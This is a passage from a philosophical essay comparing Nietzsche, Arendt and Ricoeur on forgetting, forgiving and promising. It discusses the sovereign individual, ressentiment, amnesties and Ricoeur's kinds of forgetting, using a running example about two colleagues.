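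Many readers think Nietzsche admired this figure. Keith Ansell-Pearson, in his introduction to Diethe's translation, says that culture's task is to produce such individuals, and Paul Katsafanas also defends the figure as an ideal. Others, including Christa Davis Acampora, doubt that Nietzsche admired it. Brian Leiter thinks the talk of a master of free will is satirical, since Nietzsche ridicules free will elsewhere. Lawrence Hatab has objected to seeing the figure as a forerunner of Nietzsche's creative type. Lemm (2006), in *Memory and Promise in Arendt and Nietzsche*, reports that Hatab points to the text's association of sovereignty with morality and to Nietzsche's criticism of the modern idea of freedom.

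The sceptics have some good evidence. Nietzsche introduces the figure in grand language in one section, but the figure soon disappears from the essay. The only thing he can do that others can't is keep his word, which is an ordinary expectation of a respectable merchant. Hatab (2012), in *The second essay*, also points out that Nietzsche says the problem of breeding an animal that can promise has been solved "to a large degree". Hatab takes this to mean that promising now shapes the whole human world. If so, it's strange to present the person who may promise as a rarity.

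Ken Gemes takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that the ideal is genuine and that the irony is aimed at modern readers, who recognise themselves in the flattering description but still live by the morality that the sovereign individual has left behind. This reading seems to fit the text best. Society has made most people predictable enough to sign a lease, so the problem is largely solved. But few people hold to something because they themselves willed it, rather than because they fear what will happen if they don't. Two people can therefore keep the same promise in the same way when only one of them is sovereign. The account of the memory of the will would still hold even if Leiter were right, because Nietzsche gives it before he introduces the sovereign individual.

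Lemm connects the sovereign individual to forgetting through a bolder proposal, that he has overcome the memory of the will rather than perfected it. On her reading, society forced this memory on the human animal, and it produces obedient creatures whose promises nobody should trust. The sovereign individual breaks free of this training through a return of animal forgetfulness. He forgets his society's moral and political norms in the name of his own standard of value. He is reliable by instinct and could not act otherwise.

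Lemm finds two kinds of promise in Nietzsche. One depends on memory overcoming forgetfulness and makes the future as secure as the past, which life needs when it has to preserve itself. When life has to renew itself, it needs the other kind, in which forgetfulness prevails and the promise breaks with the past for the sake of something new. She thinks Nietzsche valued the two equally. She uses the distinction against the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who treated the memory of the will and the sovereign individual's will as the same thing.

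Lemm is right that Nietzsche uses one idea for two things. The five or six "I will nots" that torture burned in are hardly an "active desire not to let go", and a reader needs some way to tell the frightened debtor from the person who keeps his word. But Nietzsche doesn't mention forgetting in the section on the sovereign individual. He praises an "enduring, unbreakable will", which sounds like the memory of the will at full strength. He does say that the sovereign individual has freed himself from the morality of custom, but a person can free himself from a rule and still remember it, just as people who leave a strict religion can often recite its prohibitions for the rest of their lives.

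It is also unclear how forgetfulness could outweigh memory in a promise. A revolutionary who promises his followers a new constitution may need to forget his reverence for the old one, but he has to remember the promise to keep it. Lemm allows for this when she says that in every promise memory works both for and against forgetfulness, and this weaker claim is believable. Her best evidence is the instinct of responsibility. A person for whom responsibility is second nature doesn't have to think about the rule or the punishment that first taught it, and he can stay reliable even if he forgets how he became so. Elliott also denies that active forgetting is only a relic of our animal past, but he bases this on its everyday role in the mind rather than on the sovereign individual.

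### Grudges, and the man who could not forgive

Nietzsche's best-known attack on morality also centres on the person who cannot finish with an experience. *Ressentiment* is his term for a grievance that a person neither acts on nor lets go, and that comes to shape what he values. In the tenth section of the first essay, Nietzsche says that a revolt in morality began when the resentment of the powerless became creative. Unable to strike back at their masters, they took an imaginary revenge by calling the masters evil and their own weakness good. He describes the resentful man as someone who has learned to keep silent, to wait and not to forget. He says that noble people feel resentment too, but they use it up by reacting immediately, so it does not poison them.

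Nietzsche's counter-example is Mirabeau, the French revolutionary statesman. Mirabeau had no memory for insults and mean tricks. He forgot them, so he could not forgive them. Nietzsche attributes this to a surplus of the power to shape, heal and forget, which he had called "plastic power" in 1874. Such a man shakes off with one shrug what would burrow into others, and Nietzsche adds that real love of one's enemies would be possible only in him.

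Resentful people also keep some things out of mind, so they differ from healthy people in more than remembering what the healthy forget. Millgram takes up a puzzle from the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner about the revenge of the powerless, which includes picturing their masters in hell. If they made hell up, they must know that it is imaginary, and then it should give them little satisfaction. They can enjoy it only if they have forgotten inventing it. Leiter replies that they could have invented it unconsciously, so that they had nothing to forget. In either case, the resentful person remembers the injury but is unaware of his own part in making up the story he tells about it. This benefits him, much as the doorkeeper benefits the healthy.

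Resentment and promising are also closer than Nietzsche suggests. The phrase "memory of the will" goes back to Johann Friedrich Herbart, a philosopher who wrote on education and thought that revenge showed more of it than anything else. A man who swears to ruin his brother's murderer and does so twenty years later has kept a long chain of the will unbroken. Nietzsche could reply that this man is not resentful in his sense, because he eventually acts, while the resentful man goes on suffering from the injury and does not plan to act. The difference is real, but people may find it hard to see in themselves. If Marta resolves never to work with her colleague again and keeps to it for eight years, she may believe she is keeping to a decision when she is only unable to get over an insult. One test would be whether she could drop the resolution if she found a good reason to.

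Nietzsche says in *Ecce Homo*, the autobiography he finished in 1888, that long illness taught him what resentment is. A sick person, he writes in the chapter "Why I Am So Wise", can't get rid of anything or get over anything. Everything wounds him, and memory is like a festering sore. Resentment is the worst thing for him because nothing uses up his remaining strength faster. Nietzsche's remedy is to stop reacting altogether, which he calls Russian fatalism, after the soldier who finds the campaign too hard and finally lies down in the snow. He says he did this himself when he stayed for years in nearly unbearable places and company, because trying to change them would have drained him more.

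This advice is for people who have failed to forget, and it doesn't involve forgetting. The soldier in the snow knows exactly how bad the campaign is but has stopped responding to it. So Nietzsche allows that people can keep a painful memory and prevent its worst effects, at least for a while, if they do very little. The second essay of the *Genealogy* describes another remedy that leaves the memory intact. Once a strong authority sets up laws, it treats an injury as an offence against the law and not only against the victim, and people gradually learn to judge the deed impersonally. Nietzsche says that even the victim eventually learns to do this, though later than everyone else.

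### Forgetting instead of forgiving

Mirabeau's inability to forgive could mean that he lacked a virtue or that he had no need of it. Turner (2025) explores the second possibility in *Nietzsche's Ethics of Forgiving and Forgetting*. On her reading, Nietzsche holds in both the essay on history and the *Genealogy* that a healthy psyche, whether a nation's or an individual's, must be able to relieve itself of the burden of the past. She argues that active forgetting, a natural capacity that too much memory has suppressed, may be an alternative to the moral ideal of forgiveness. She thinks it can also be an ethical principle in its own right.

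The proposal is attractive because a person who forgives has to keep the wrong in view long enough to forgive it, and may enjoy the superior position this gives her. Mirabeau simply forgot the wrongs done to him, so his enemies never had to feel grateful to him. But it is difficult to see how people could follow this as a principle, since such forgetting happens without anyone's intending it and nobody can decide to have a memory like Mirabeau's.

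People can perhaps encourage active forgetting. Nietzsche closely studied a psychology textbook by the Danish philosopher Harald Höffding, who taught that we cannot fight an unwelcome idea directly and can only displace it with others. Höffding wrote that someone who wants to forget must find large and powerful interests to absorb his thinking. Applied as a principle, active forgetting might therefore mean that Marta should take up work that absorbs her and stop rehearsing the staff meeting with her friends. That is sensible advice, but it concerns Walker's kind of forgetting, which a person brings about on purpose, rather than Nietzsche's mechanism.

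Forgetting also cannot do everything that forgiving does. If the colleague comes to Marta after eight years to apologise and she has forgotten what he did, he does not get the forgiveness he came for. Someone who forgets injuries also forgets who is likely to inflict the next one. Mirabeau suits Nietzsche's argument because his injuries were insults, which a busy and self-assured man can safely forget. Nietzsche extends the point to misfortunes and even to a person's own misdeeds without arguing that these are similar to insults.

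Extending forgetting to a person's own misdeeds brings back the question of what decides between forgetting and remembering. The historical Mirabeau was notorious for his debts. If a man forgets the wrongs he commits as easily as the wrongs he suffers, it is unclear why he would remember what he owes. Nietzsche wants a person strong enough to forget like Mirabeau and reliable enough to promise like the sovereign individual. Such a person would have to forget without losing exactly the things he has willed. The will would then have to guide his forgetting, which would make it less like digestion than Nietzsche claims.

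## Arendt: forgiving and promising in place of forgetting

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) offers a way to avoid Nietzsche's difficulty about how one mind could forget its injuries but remember its promises. She agrees that people need some release from the past and some hold on the future, but she thinks they depend on one another for both. Others release us from a deed by forgiving it, without anyone having to forget it.

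Arendt had good reason not to rely on forgetting. She was a Jew who had fled Nazi Germany, and Lemm says she believed the future of politics depended on keeping the memory of totalitarianism alive.

### Beginning something among other people

Arendt divides human activity into three kinds. Labour keeps the body alive, work makes lasting objects, and *action* is what people do in one another's company through words and deeds, starting something that nobody could have expected. Cooking a meal is labour, building a table is work, and proposing a strike to fellow workers is action.

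Arendt calls this capacity to begin something new *natality*. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendtian Action* (2014) notes that natality relies on birth but is not the same as it. Every person comes into the world as a newcomer, and Arendt thinks we repeat this arrival, in a kind of second birth, whenever we speak or act among others.

Arendt's account of action treats memory much more favorably than Nietzsche did in 1874. A speech is over when the speaker sits down, so it lasts only if people witnessed it and keep talking about it. She thinks people need a shared public world partly to preserve such acts, and she quotes the statesman Pericles's boast that Athens had left everlasting remembrance of its good and evil deeds.

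One drawback of acting among others is that it is irreversible, because they can act too. A carpenter who dislikes his table can break it up and start again, but if he insults his business partner, the partner responds, other people respond to the partner, and the carpenter cannot undo any of it. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Forgiveness* (2013) quotes Arendt's remark that people have never been able to undo the processes they start by acting, or even control them reliably.

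Action is also unpredictable, partly because nobody can foresee how a community of equals will respond, and partly because none of us can guarantee today who we will be tomorrow. Arendt thinks we must accept the first uncertainty to live with others and the second to be free. She rejects the Stoic solution of staying out of human affairs to remain one's own master. She says this exchanges the real world for an imaginary one in which other people do not exist.

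The remedies she proposes are themselves kinds of action. Forgiving answers irreversibility, and promising answers unpredictability.

### What forgiving undoes

Arendt argues that without forgiveness, our capacity to act could be confined to a single deed. We would be stuck with its consequences forever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who could not break his own spell. She credits Jesus of Nazareth with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and she thinks the discovery is valid outside religion too. She notes that *aphienai*, the Greek word for "forgive" in the Gospels, originally meant to dismiss or release. The word translated as "sin" is closer to "missing the mark", and the word translated as "repent" means to change one's mind. In her view, people go astray every day simply by acting among others, and they can remain free agents only through "constant mutual release".

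Arendt's claim about the single deed is too strong. Someone whose old neighbours will never forgive him can move to a town where nobody has heard of him and act there perfectly well. But he has to leave everyone who knows what he did. Her claim is more convincing about people who have to go on living together, the case that interests her.

Arendt contrasts forgiveness with vengeance. Vengeance is the natural reaction to a wrong, so people can expect and even calculate it. It also continues the process the wrong began, because it gives somebody else a reason to strike back. Nobody can predict forgiveness, so she calls it the only reaction that also starts something new. It frees both the forgiver and the wrongdoer.

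This unpredictability means that someone who hesitates to act because he may do harm cannot count on forgiveness as a remedy. Brandes (2010), in *Nietzsche, Arendt, and the Promise of the Future*, discusses a suggestion by Susannah Gottlieb that would help such a person. Gottlieb thinks that no one could dare to promise anything unless somebody had already promised to forgive a failure to keep the promise. Brandes agrees that Arendt puts forgiving before promising, but finds no such original promise in her text.

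Arendt considers punishment an alternative to forgiveness rather than its opposite, since both are attempts to end something that might otherwise go on indefinitely. She adds that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish, or punish what has turned out to be unforgivable. She is thinking of offences for which no penalty is adequate, which philosophers since Kant have called radical evil, and evidently of Nazi crimes.

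Wonicki (2020), in *Between the ethics of forgiveness and the unforgivable*, thinks that Arendt moved from an ethics of forgiveness to a philosophy of the unforgivable after she attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The trial did change how she explained evil, which she now called banal, but she had already written in 1958 that some crimes are beyond forgiveness.

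Ordinary deliberate wrongs are harder to place. In *The Human Condition* the duty to forgive covers what people do unknowingly and does not extend to "willed evil", which Arendt considers rare. A planned theft is willed, so she seems to exclude it. Yet courts punish theft every day, so it passes her other test, that people can forgive only what they can punish. She could reply that even a thief does not know most of what will follow from his theft, and that people can release him from those consequences. Much of what people forgive, including most insults, falls between an honest mistake and radical evil, and she says little about it.

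### A wrong that everyone remembers

Suppose Marta forgets the promise she made to Tomas in January and doesn't open his manuscript in June. She doesn't know he is relying on her comments for a fellowship application due on 1 July. He sends the manuscript off as it stands and doesn't get the fellowship. The whole department hears about it.

Marta can't win the fellowship back for him. Tomas could take revenge by voting against her next project, which would give her a grievance of her own. The head of department could punish her by assigning the junior colleagues she mentors to someone else, and everyone might then consider the matter closed. Or Tomas could forgive her. In September he tells her that he won't hold it against her and asks if she would like to write a paper with him.

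Tomas and everybody else still know exactly what happened, and he asks her to put the deadlines in her diary this time. But the events of June no longer determine how he treats her, so she can make him a new promise and he can accept it. If they had both forgotten the episode, they might also have written the paper together, but they would have had no reason to use the diary, and an old e-mail could have reopened the quarrel at any time.

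So people can start afresh with one another without forgetting, at least in cases like this. Wonicki draws the same conclusion about whole societies. He says that forgiveness, as Arendt understands it, stops the past from fully determining the present without erasing a wrong from public memory or excusing the wrongdoer from responsibility. He also warns against taking literally her claim that forgiving "undoes" a deed. Forgiving presupposes an offence, which the forgiver remembers.

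The political theorist Bonnie Honig disagrees with this reading and compares Arendt's forgiveness to the way Nietzsche's nobles shrug off an injury. The original meaning of *aphienai* gives Honig some support, but a creditor can release a debtor and still remember the debt. Brandes objects that forgiving involves more than dismissing, and cites the philosopher Charles Griswold, who says that forgetting a wrong differs deeply from forgiving it even when both end resentment. If ending resentment were enough for forgiveness, Brandes adds, people could forgive alone through self-discipline, which Arendt denies. Lemm goes further and calls Arendt's forgiveness a form of memory, which returns to a beginning so that a person can begin again.

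Forgiveness still requires Tomas to set the broken promise aside when he decides whether to work with Marta, and Basu would count that as a kind of forgetting. Forgiveness also does less for Marta's state of mind than Nietzsche's forgetting would. She may lie awake over the fellowship long after Tomas has stopped minding, like Nietzsche's dyspeptic, who is never done with anything. Arendt explains how other people can let someone act again, but her account only partly covers whether that person feels able to.

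### Why nobody can do it alone

Arendt says that nobody can forgive himself. She argues that people forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it, and that who a person is shows in what he says and does. Others see this more clearly than he does. Marta therefore can't clearly see the person for whose sake she would forgive her own broken promise. Arendt thinks respect is enough for forgiveness, although Christians have often thought it requires love. In her view, we owe people respect whether or not we admire them.

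Even if Marta knows herself imperfectly, that does not explain why she cannot forgive herself, because Tomas also knows her imperfectly and he can forgive her. A simpler explanation is that Tomas lost the fellowship, so the complaint is his and she cannot waive it. This supports Arendt's conclusion only for wrongs done to others, so it leaves open whether someone could forgive herself for wasting her own talent.

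Arendt similarly claims that without promises we could not keep our identities and would be lost in the contradictions of our own hearts. Other people are needed to confirm that the person who keeps the promise is the one who made it. If Marta privately resolves to learn Greek and gives up in March, nobody will notice, and she can tell herself that she never meant it. Some people do keep private resolutions, such as to give up smoking.

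On the next page Arendt allows for something like this. She writes that the way others forgive us and make promises to us determines how far we may be able to forgive ourselves or keep promises that concern only ourselves. This weaker claim is easier to accept, since a child who has never seen anyone keep a promise to her would probably find it hard to take her own resolutions seriously. But the weaker claim means that people can forgive and promise alone once they have learned to do so from others.

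### What she takes from Nietzsche

Arendt is closest to Nietzsche on promising. She accepts his view that the memory of the will distinguishes human from animal life, and says he saw the connection between promising and sovereignty with unequalled clarity. But she disagrees with him about who can be sovereign. He located the source of power in the isolated individual's will, which she calls a modern prejudice. In her view, no individual can be sovereign, because nobody lives on the earth alone. When many people bind themselves to an agreed purpose, however, they gain a limited sovereignty, since they can deal with part of the future as though it were the present.

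The disagreement is part of a larger one about freedom and the will. Zerilli's *From Willing to Judging* describes how Arendt tried to break with the modern habit of equating freedom with willing. Because willing means giving orders, people who equate the two come to think of power as ruling over others.

According to Brandes, Nietzsche thinks a promise steadies the person who makes it, while Arendt thinks it sets up something outside him, such as a relationship or a shared undertaking. Following Judith Butler, Brandes also argues that Nietzsche's noble promiser need not keep to the original meaning of his word, and shows his nobility by reinterpreting it as circumstances change. On this view, Marta could decide in June that her promise to read Tomas's manuscript had really been a promise to encourage him. If a promise exists between two people, as Arendt thinks, Marta can't revise it by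 herself and has to ask Tomas to release her.

### Lemm's objections

Lemm thinks Arendt went wrong by understanding promises only in terms of memory. On Lemm's reading of Arendt, a promise takes a group back to the moment when its members agreed on a purpose, and so draws the future into the past. But Arendt also says that freedom is the power to begin, and Lemm asks how going back to the past could produce anything new. She believes forgetting is the missing connection between promising and freedom, because Nietzsche showed that all action requires forgetting.

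Arendt's defenders can answer that she traces beginnings to natality and expects promises only to give some stability to what people have begun. Forgiving, which Lemm sets aside for reasons of space except in a note, releases people from earlier deeds so that they can begin again. Lemm's paraphrase also changes Arendt's text in favor of her own reading, since it has Arendt praising the capacity to dispose of the future as if it were *past*, where Arendt wrote "as though it were the present". Arendt doesn't explain how anyone manages to begin something, and even calls it a miracle, but forgetting would not explain it either, because forgetting old plans removes an obstacle without supplying a new plan.

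Lemm next objects to Arendt's wish for constitutions and treaties to secure what people have promised one another. Lemm argues that such institutions are a means of control, and that they work against the unreliability and unpredictability that Arendt calls the price of freedom. They may therefore threaten the freedom they are meant to protect.

Arendt saw this danger. She compares promises to islands of certainty in an ocean of uncertainty, and says that they lose their binding power when people use them to map out the whole future. A constitution that fixes how to hold elections leaves open who will win and what the winners will do. But she gives no rule for how much of the future promises may settle. Most citizens also never made the promise themselves, since they were born under a constitution that other people agreed on. Natality implies that each generation must be able to change what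 it inherits, so a defender of Arendt should at least insist on a workable way to amend constitutions. Lemm wants a more disruptive kind of promise that keeps challenging institutions from outside. Even she concludes that a society also needs Arendt's institutions to remember totalitarianism and prevent its return.

Finally, Lemm suspects that promising involves force. We speak of *making*, *keeping* and *holding to* a promise, which are all words for things we do with our hands. Arendt herself warned that violence comes in when people treat politics as a kind of making. Lemm also points out that Arendt praises Nietzsche's memory of the will without mentioning the blood and torture that he says went into producing it.

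The verbs are weak evidence, since people also make friends and keep company. Margaret Canovan explains in her introduction to the 1998 edition of Arendt's book that Arendt's warning was based on how a craftsman works. He forces his material to fit a model, and the material has no say. Tomas and Marta both have a say in what they promise each other. This answer works less well for the founding of states. Wonicki notes that Arendt, in her later book on revolution, linked political beginnings with violence and used Cain's killing of Abel as an example. The answer also doesn't cover what happens when someone refuses to keep a promise. A court that enforces a contract uses force against a person who no longer agrees to it, even if she agreed freely at the time.

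## Ricoeur: the kinds of forgetting and their limits

Arendt distinguished forgiving from forgetting but said little about forgetting itself. Ricoeur, who drew on her account of forgiving and promising, wrote a long chapter on forgetting in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (French 2000, English 2004). He sorts forgetting into several kinds, asks how far people suffer each kind or bring it about, and considers whether forgetting is ever desirable.

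Ricoeur approached forgetting as a defender of memory. He wrote that he was troubled by too much memory in some places and too much forgetting in others, and he wanted a politics of "just memory". Gagnebin (2019), in *Les empêchements de la mémoire*, contrasts him with the historian Pierre Nora, who complained of France's "commemorative bulimia" and trusted critical history to restrain it. Ricoeur thought memory had to come first, because without it we would have no sense that anything had happened before now. But he also thought it would be monstrous to remember everything, as Borges's Funes does, so he asked what the right measure of forgetting might be.

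Ricoeur classifies forgetting along two axes. The first runs from deep to manifest. Deep forgetting concerns what becomes of the traces our experiences leave, whether or not we try to remember anything. Manifest forgetting appears when people try to recall the past, tell stories about it or commemorate it. The second axis, which he uses mainly for manifest forgetting, runs from passive to active. Someone whose mind blocks a painful memory is mostly passive. A citizen who avoids finding out what his government did is partly responsible for his ignorance, and a parliament that passes an amnesty acts deliberately.

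### Lost traces and memories in reserve

An event can leave a trace in a document, in the brain or in the mind of the person it affected. Documents and brains are physical, so fire or disease can destroy their traces for good. Ricoeur calls this the effacement of traces and says we lament it as we lament ageing and death. But he hesitates to treat it as a malfunction like amnesia, because ordinary forgetting is closely tied to ordinary remembering.

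Ricoeur accepts that remembering requires a brain, but he doubts that traces in the brain explain what remembering is. The trace that the staff meeting left in Marta's brain exists wholly in the present. The rings of a felled tree likewise stand for past years only when somebody counts them that way. To remember the meeting, Marta has to take something present as a sign of something that is over. Ricoeur compares the brain's role to that of Socrates's body in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates needs a body to sit in prison, but he sits there because he obeys the laws of Athens.

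Ricoeur takes recognition, which he calls the small miracle of memory, as evidence that something besides the brain trace survives. Suppose Marta is leafing through an album when she remembers a childhood friend and thinks, "That's her!" Ricoeur argues that she must have lost the memory for it to return, but that something of the first impression must have lasted for her to recognise it. Memories that last unnoticed but can return make up what he calls reserve forgetting. He concludes that we forget less than we think or fear.

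The argument comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose *Matter and Memory* appeared in 1896. Bergson held that the brain is an organ of action, which helps us recall what is useful for our present task but does not store memories. In his view, the memories we are not using go on existing without our awareness, much as the furniture in the next room does. He also thought that a memory forms at the same moment as the experience. Ricoeur accepts this psychology but leaves aside Bergson's metaphysics, in which the material world consists of images.

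Ricoeur added the idea that such survival is a kind of *forgetting*. According to Dessingué's *Towards a Phenomenology of Memory and Forgetting* (2011), Ricoeur disagrees here with Bergson, because Bergson saw forgetting only as deletion. Ricoeur describes Bergson in nearly the same way. But in the passage they both cite, Bergson wrote that the brain banishes unneeded recollections *provisionally*. This sounds more like reserve forgetting than deletion, so the disagreement may be mostly about the word "forgetting".

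Ricoeur also uses Heidegger's remark that remembering is possible only on the basis of forgetting. This would be absurd if forgetting always destroyed memories, but it makes sense if forgetting can also keep them in reserve. Heidegger preferred to describe the past as what *has been* rather than as what is *no longer*. Ricoeur takes this to mean that we can lose our hold on the past, but nobody can undo the fact that it happened. This is true, but it does not show that anything survives in a mind, since a meeting would still have taken place even if every trace of it had vanished.

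The argument from recognition is better, though it applies only to memories that return. It also depends on people recognising things correctly, and Ricoeur admits that they can be wrong, as when someone mistakes a distant tree for a person he knows. Lythgoe (2014), in *Social imagination, abused memory, and the political place of history*, explains that Ricoeur holds memory to the ideal of faithfulness to the original experience because recognition can be mistaken. On Lythgoe's reading, believing a memory means vouching for it, which is less than knowing that it is accurate.

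Ricoeur objects that a brain trace is wholly present and so cannot by itself refer to the past, but a lasting impression in the mind is also present. He answers that impressions by their nature keep a mark of absence and distance. He offers this only as a presupposition, and it comes close to assuming what he needs to explain. The idea of reserve forgetting doesn't depend on this presupposition, since Bjork and Vanderhuele's evidence from cues and relearning also supports the idea.

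Ricoeur stretches the idea when he includes habits, the rules of grammar and even the basic structures of thought in the reserve. Someone who isn't thinking about the rules of chess has not forgotten them in any ordinary sense. His category therefore covers both memories that are out of reach and those that are merely dormant.

### Repeating instead of remembering

The first manifest kind of forgetting is *blocked memory*, in which a memory survives but something stops the person from reaching it. Ricoeur takes his account of it from two essays by Freud. In "Remembering, Repeating and Working-Through" (1914), Freud observed that some patients act out what they can't remember. A man who does not recall defying his parents may be defiant towards his analyst. His past still affects him without his knowing it, and he can recover some of that past by working patiently against his own resistance.

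The other essay, "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917), deals with loss. People who mourn gradually withdraw their attachment from someone or something they have lost, while melancholic people turn their reproaches on themselves. Ricoeur combines the two essays and argues that the work of remembering needs the work of mourning. A patient may recover the memory of a parent who neglected him and still wait for that parent's approval. To be free of the past, he also has to accept that he will never have that approval.

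Freud believed that no past experience is ever destroyed, and Ricoeur calls psychoanalysis the most trustworthy ally of this idea. Psychoanalysis supports it less than he suggests, since its evidence too comes only from memories that return. Freud's theory also complicates Ricoeur's use of Bergson, because Bergson's unused memories are powerless, whereas Freud's repressed ones cause symptoms, slips of the tongue and lapses such as trying the wrong key in a door. Ricoeur tries to reconcile the two by saying Bergson's memories are powerless only from the standpoint of someone absorbed in practical tasks.

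Ricoeur then applies Freud's ideas to nations. States can lose territory, power or people and fail to mourn them. He thinks every historical community began in something like war, so one group celebrates as glory what another remembers as humiliation. Some nations commemorate their wounds endlessly and others avoid mentioning them. Ricoeur thinks both repeat the past instead of remembering it, because neither examines it critically.

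The comparison helps explain how a country can have too many anniversaries and still know little about its past. But a patient has forgotten something that happened to him, while most citizens know their country's founding wars only from what others have told them. Ricoeur admits that peoples have no analyst and suggests that public debate might take the analyst's place, although the people debating are also the patients.

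### Wanting not to know

Lythgoe points out that blocked memory comes from suffering rather than from an attempt to manipulate anyone. In *manipulated memory*, people with power use the fact that every story leaves something out. This selection is unavoidable and usually harmless, but it means one can always tell a story differently by dropping an episode or changing who is to blame. A government can impose its own version through schools and ceremonies, and the people involved lose the power to give their own account of what they did.

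Ricoeur thinks that these people often cooperate. He describes an obscure will not to find out, which he saw across Europe after the middle of the twentieth century. Such forgetting is partly passive, because people don't ask questions, but it is active enough that they are responsible for it, as they are for negligence, when they could and should have known. This differs from Nietzsche's defence of forgetting, which left truth aside.

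His main example is how France remembered the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Nazi Germany. He follows the historian Henry Rousso, who described an unfinished mourning after the war, then a period of repression, and later an obsession with the Occupation. During the repression, Gaullists and Communists both encouraged the myth of a nation of resisters. Charles de Gaulle declared that Vichy had always been null and void, and the French hurried to forget the return of the survivors of the concentration camps. The documentary *The Sorrow and the Pity* helped break the myth by putting witnesses on screen, and recalled France's own tradition of state anti-Semitism. But even during the later obsession, people concentrated so much on collaboration that they long failed to see the extermination of the Jews as a distinct crime.

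The case shows that remembering one thing can be a way of forgetting another. If so, more commemorations will not necessarily keep a country from forgetting. To Ricoeur, Holocaust denial is the promotion of false documents rather than a kind of forgetting, and historians have known how to expose such documents for centuries.

### Two commands to forget

Ricoeur calls the most active kind *commanded forgetting*, and his examples are amnesties. In 403 BC, Athenian democrats defeated the oligarchy known as the Thirty Tyrants. To prevent further revenge, the city issued a decree that forbade people to recall the misfortunes of the civil war. Each citizen also swore not to recall them, under an oath that called down curses on him if he broke it.

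Ricoeur draws on the historian Nicole Loraux, who studied the amnesty in *La Cité divisée* ("The Divided City"). The Athenians could think of their city as fighting foreign wars, but they treated civil war as alien to it. The democrats even wanted to forget that they had won. They came to prefer the word *politeia*, "constitution", to "democracy", which contains *kratos*, a word for power. Loraux says their politics rested on forgetting the unforgettable. The tragic poets kept expressing what the politicians wanted to silence, as when Electra laments a sorrow she can neither end nor forget.

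Henry IV of France went further in the Edict of Nantes, issued in 1598 after decades of war between Catholics and Protestants. He ordered that the memory of everything done on both sides since March 1585, and in the earlier troubles, should remain "extinguished and dormant", as though none of it had happened, and he banned prosecutions for these acts. He also forbade his subjects to keep any memory of these events or to reproach one another with them, and told them to live together as brothers, friends and fellow citizens. He threatened to punish anyone who disobeyed as a disturber of the peace.

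The Greek verb in the Athenian decree, *mnēsikakein*, means to recall wrongs *against* someone. An Athenian could therefore keep his oath and remember everything, as long as he didn't use his memories against his neighbours. Henry's subjects could also stop suing and insulting one another without forgetting. So both measures could work by stopping people from using their memories against each other, though Henry demanded more.

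Ricoeur doesn't condemn amnesties. He says that a society cannot be angry with itself for ever, and that an amnesty limits the revenge of the victors and reminds people that all sides committed crimes. But he thinks it is an emergency treatment for a divided society, which serves usefulness rather than truth. It removes from official memory the examples that might protect people from repeating the same crimes. It also pushes competing memories out of public discussion, so nobody can challenge them and the public loses arguments from which it might learn. These effects harm the whole society, in addition to any claim that victims have against an amnesty.

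A state can grant amnesty without imposing this kind of silence or asking anyone to forget. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission considered amnesty for individuals who confessed fully and showed that their crimes had been political. Ricoeur quotes the writer Sophie Pons, who says the aim was to reveal the crimes rather than erase them.

### Forgiveness without a duty to forget

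Ricoeur denies that anyone has a duty to forget. To command forgetting is to command amnesia, which would deprive individuals and nations of the painful crisis through which they come to understand what they did and suffered. The only forgetting he defends here is a way of speaking about evil calmly and without anger, which he says we can wish for but cannot order. On this view, Marta might one day describe the staff meeting without bitterness, but her employer would be wrong to tell her to get over it.

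Ricoeur looks to forgiveness for a new beginning. He thinks Arendt did not go far enough when she said that forgiving releases people from the consequences of a deed. For him, it should also release the person from the deed itself, with the forgiver telling her that she is better than her actions. If Tomas forgives Marta for neglecting his manuscript, he condemns what she did but trusts that she is capable of acting differently.

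Jacques Derrida objected that forgiving a guilty person while condemning the act means forgiving someone other than the person who did it. Ricoeur replies that no single act uses up a person's capacity to act. The woman who broke this promise was also able to keep it, and Tomas addresses that same woman. Ricoeur reasonably calls this an act of trust, because Tomas has no guarantee that she will do better. The trust would also mean little if neither of them remembered the broken promise, because there would be no known failure for her to improve on.

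### Why there is no happy forgetting

Ricoeur concludes in the epilogue that forgetting cannot be happy in the way that memory can. By "happy" he means successful as well as pleasant. Memory is happy when it faithfully recovers something past, and he hopes it will also be at peace and fair to other people's suffering. Readers could easily take him for an advocate of happy forgetting, because he opens his chapter by mentioning it as part of the horizon of his whole inquiry.

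His first reason is that forgetting is not an event. A memory arrives at a particular moment, and the person recognises it, but nobody experiences a memory leaving. At most, Marta notices that she *had* forgotten the insult, and by then she remembers it again. She cannot enjoy having forgotten it as she enjoys recognising her friend.

Here Ricoeur replies to the opening of Nietzsche's second essay in the *Genealogy*. He accepts Nietzsche's description of forgetting as a force and quotes his description of it as a doorkeeper. But he asks how we could know of this force, and answers that we know it only through memory, which suspends it when we make a promise. By binding ourselves this way, we free ourselves from something that was a force but not yet a will.

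Ricoeur's reply doesn't refute Nietzsche, who himself said that we notice this forgetting no more than we notice digestion. Many bodily processes are active even though we know them only by their effects. The reply is a stronger objection to treating active forgetting as an achievement. If Marta cannot observe herself forgetting, she cannot practise it and see whether she is improving, as she could with recalling names.

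Ricoeur considers the objection that people do cause forgetting when they avoid the truth. He answers that such avoidance consists of many particular occasions on which they failed to act. They can recall these occasions afterwards, so here too memory reveals the forgetting. For example, a man who never asked where his deported neighbours had gone can remember the evenings when he might have asked.

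Another reason is that people cannot resolve some situations, such as a conflict with no possible settlement or a wrong that nobody can repair. Ricoeur thinks these situations call for mourning. People have to admit that the loss is permanent and look patiently for compromises, and they can do neither if they have forgotten what they lost.

He considers his last reason the strongest. Effacement destroys memories while reserve forgetting preserves them, and human beings have no higher standpoint from which to survey both. Unless a memory returns, Marta can't tell whether it was destroyed or preserved, so she can't celebrate a painful memory as gone for good or count on a precious one being safe.

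This shows that nobody can be sure, from the inside, of having forgotten for good, but not that forgetting never makes anyone happier. Marta's friends might notice that she has stopped mentioning the insult and become more cheerful at work, and they might be right to think that forgetting it helped. Similarly, people judge that dreamless sleep did them good without having been aware of it. Ricoeur has good grounds for denying that we can experience forgetting as a success, but Nietzsche needs to claim only that it does us good.

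### From an art of forgetting to carefree memory

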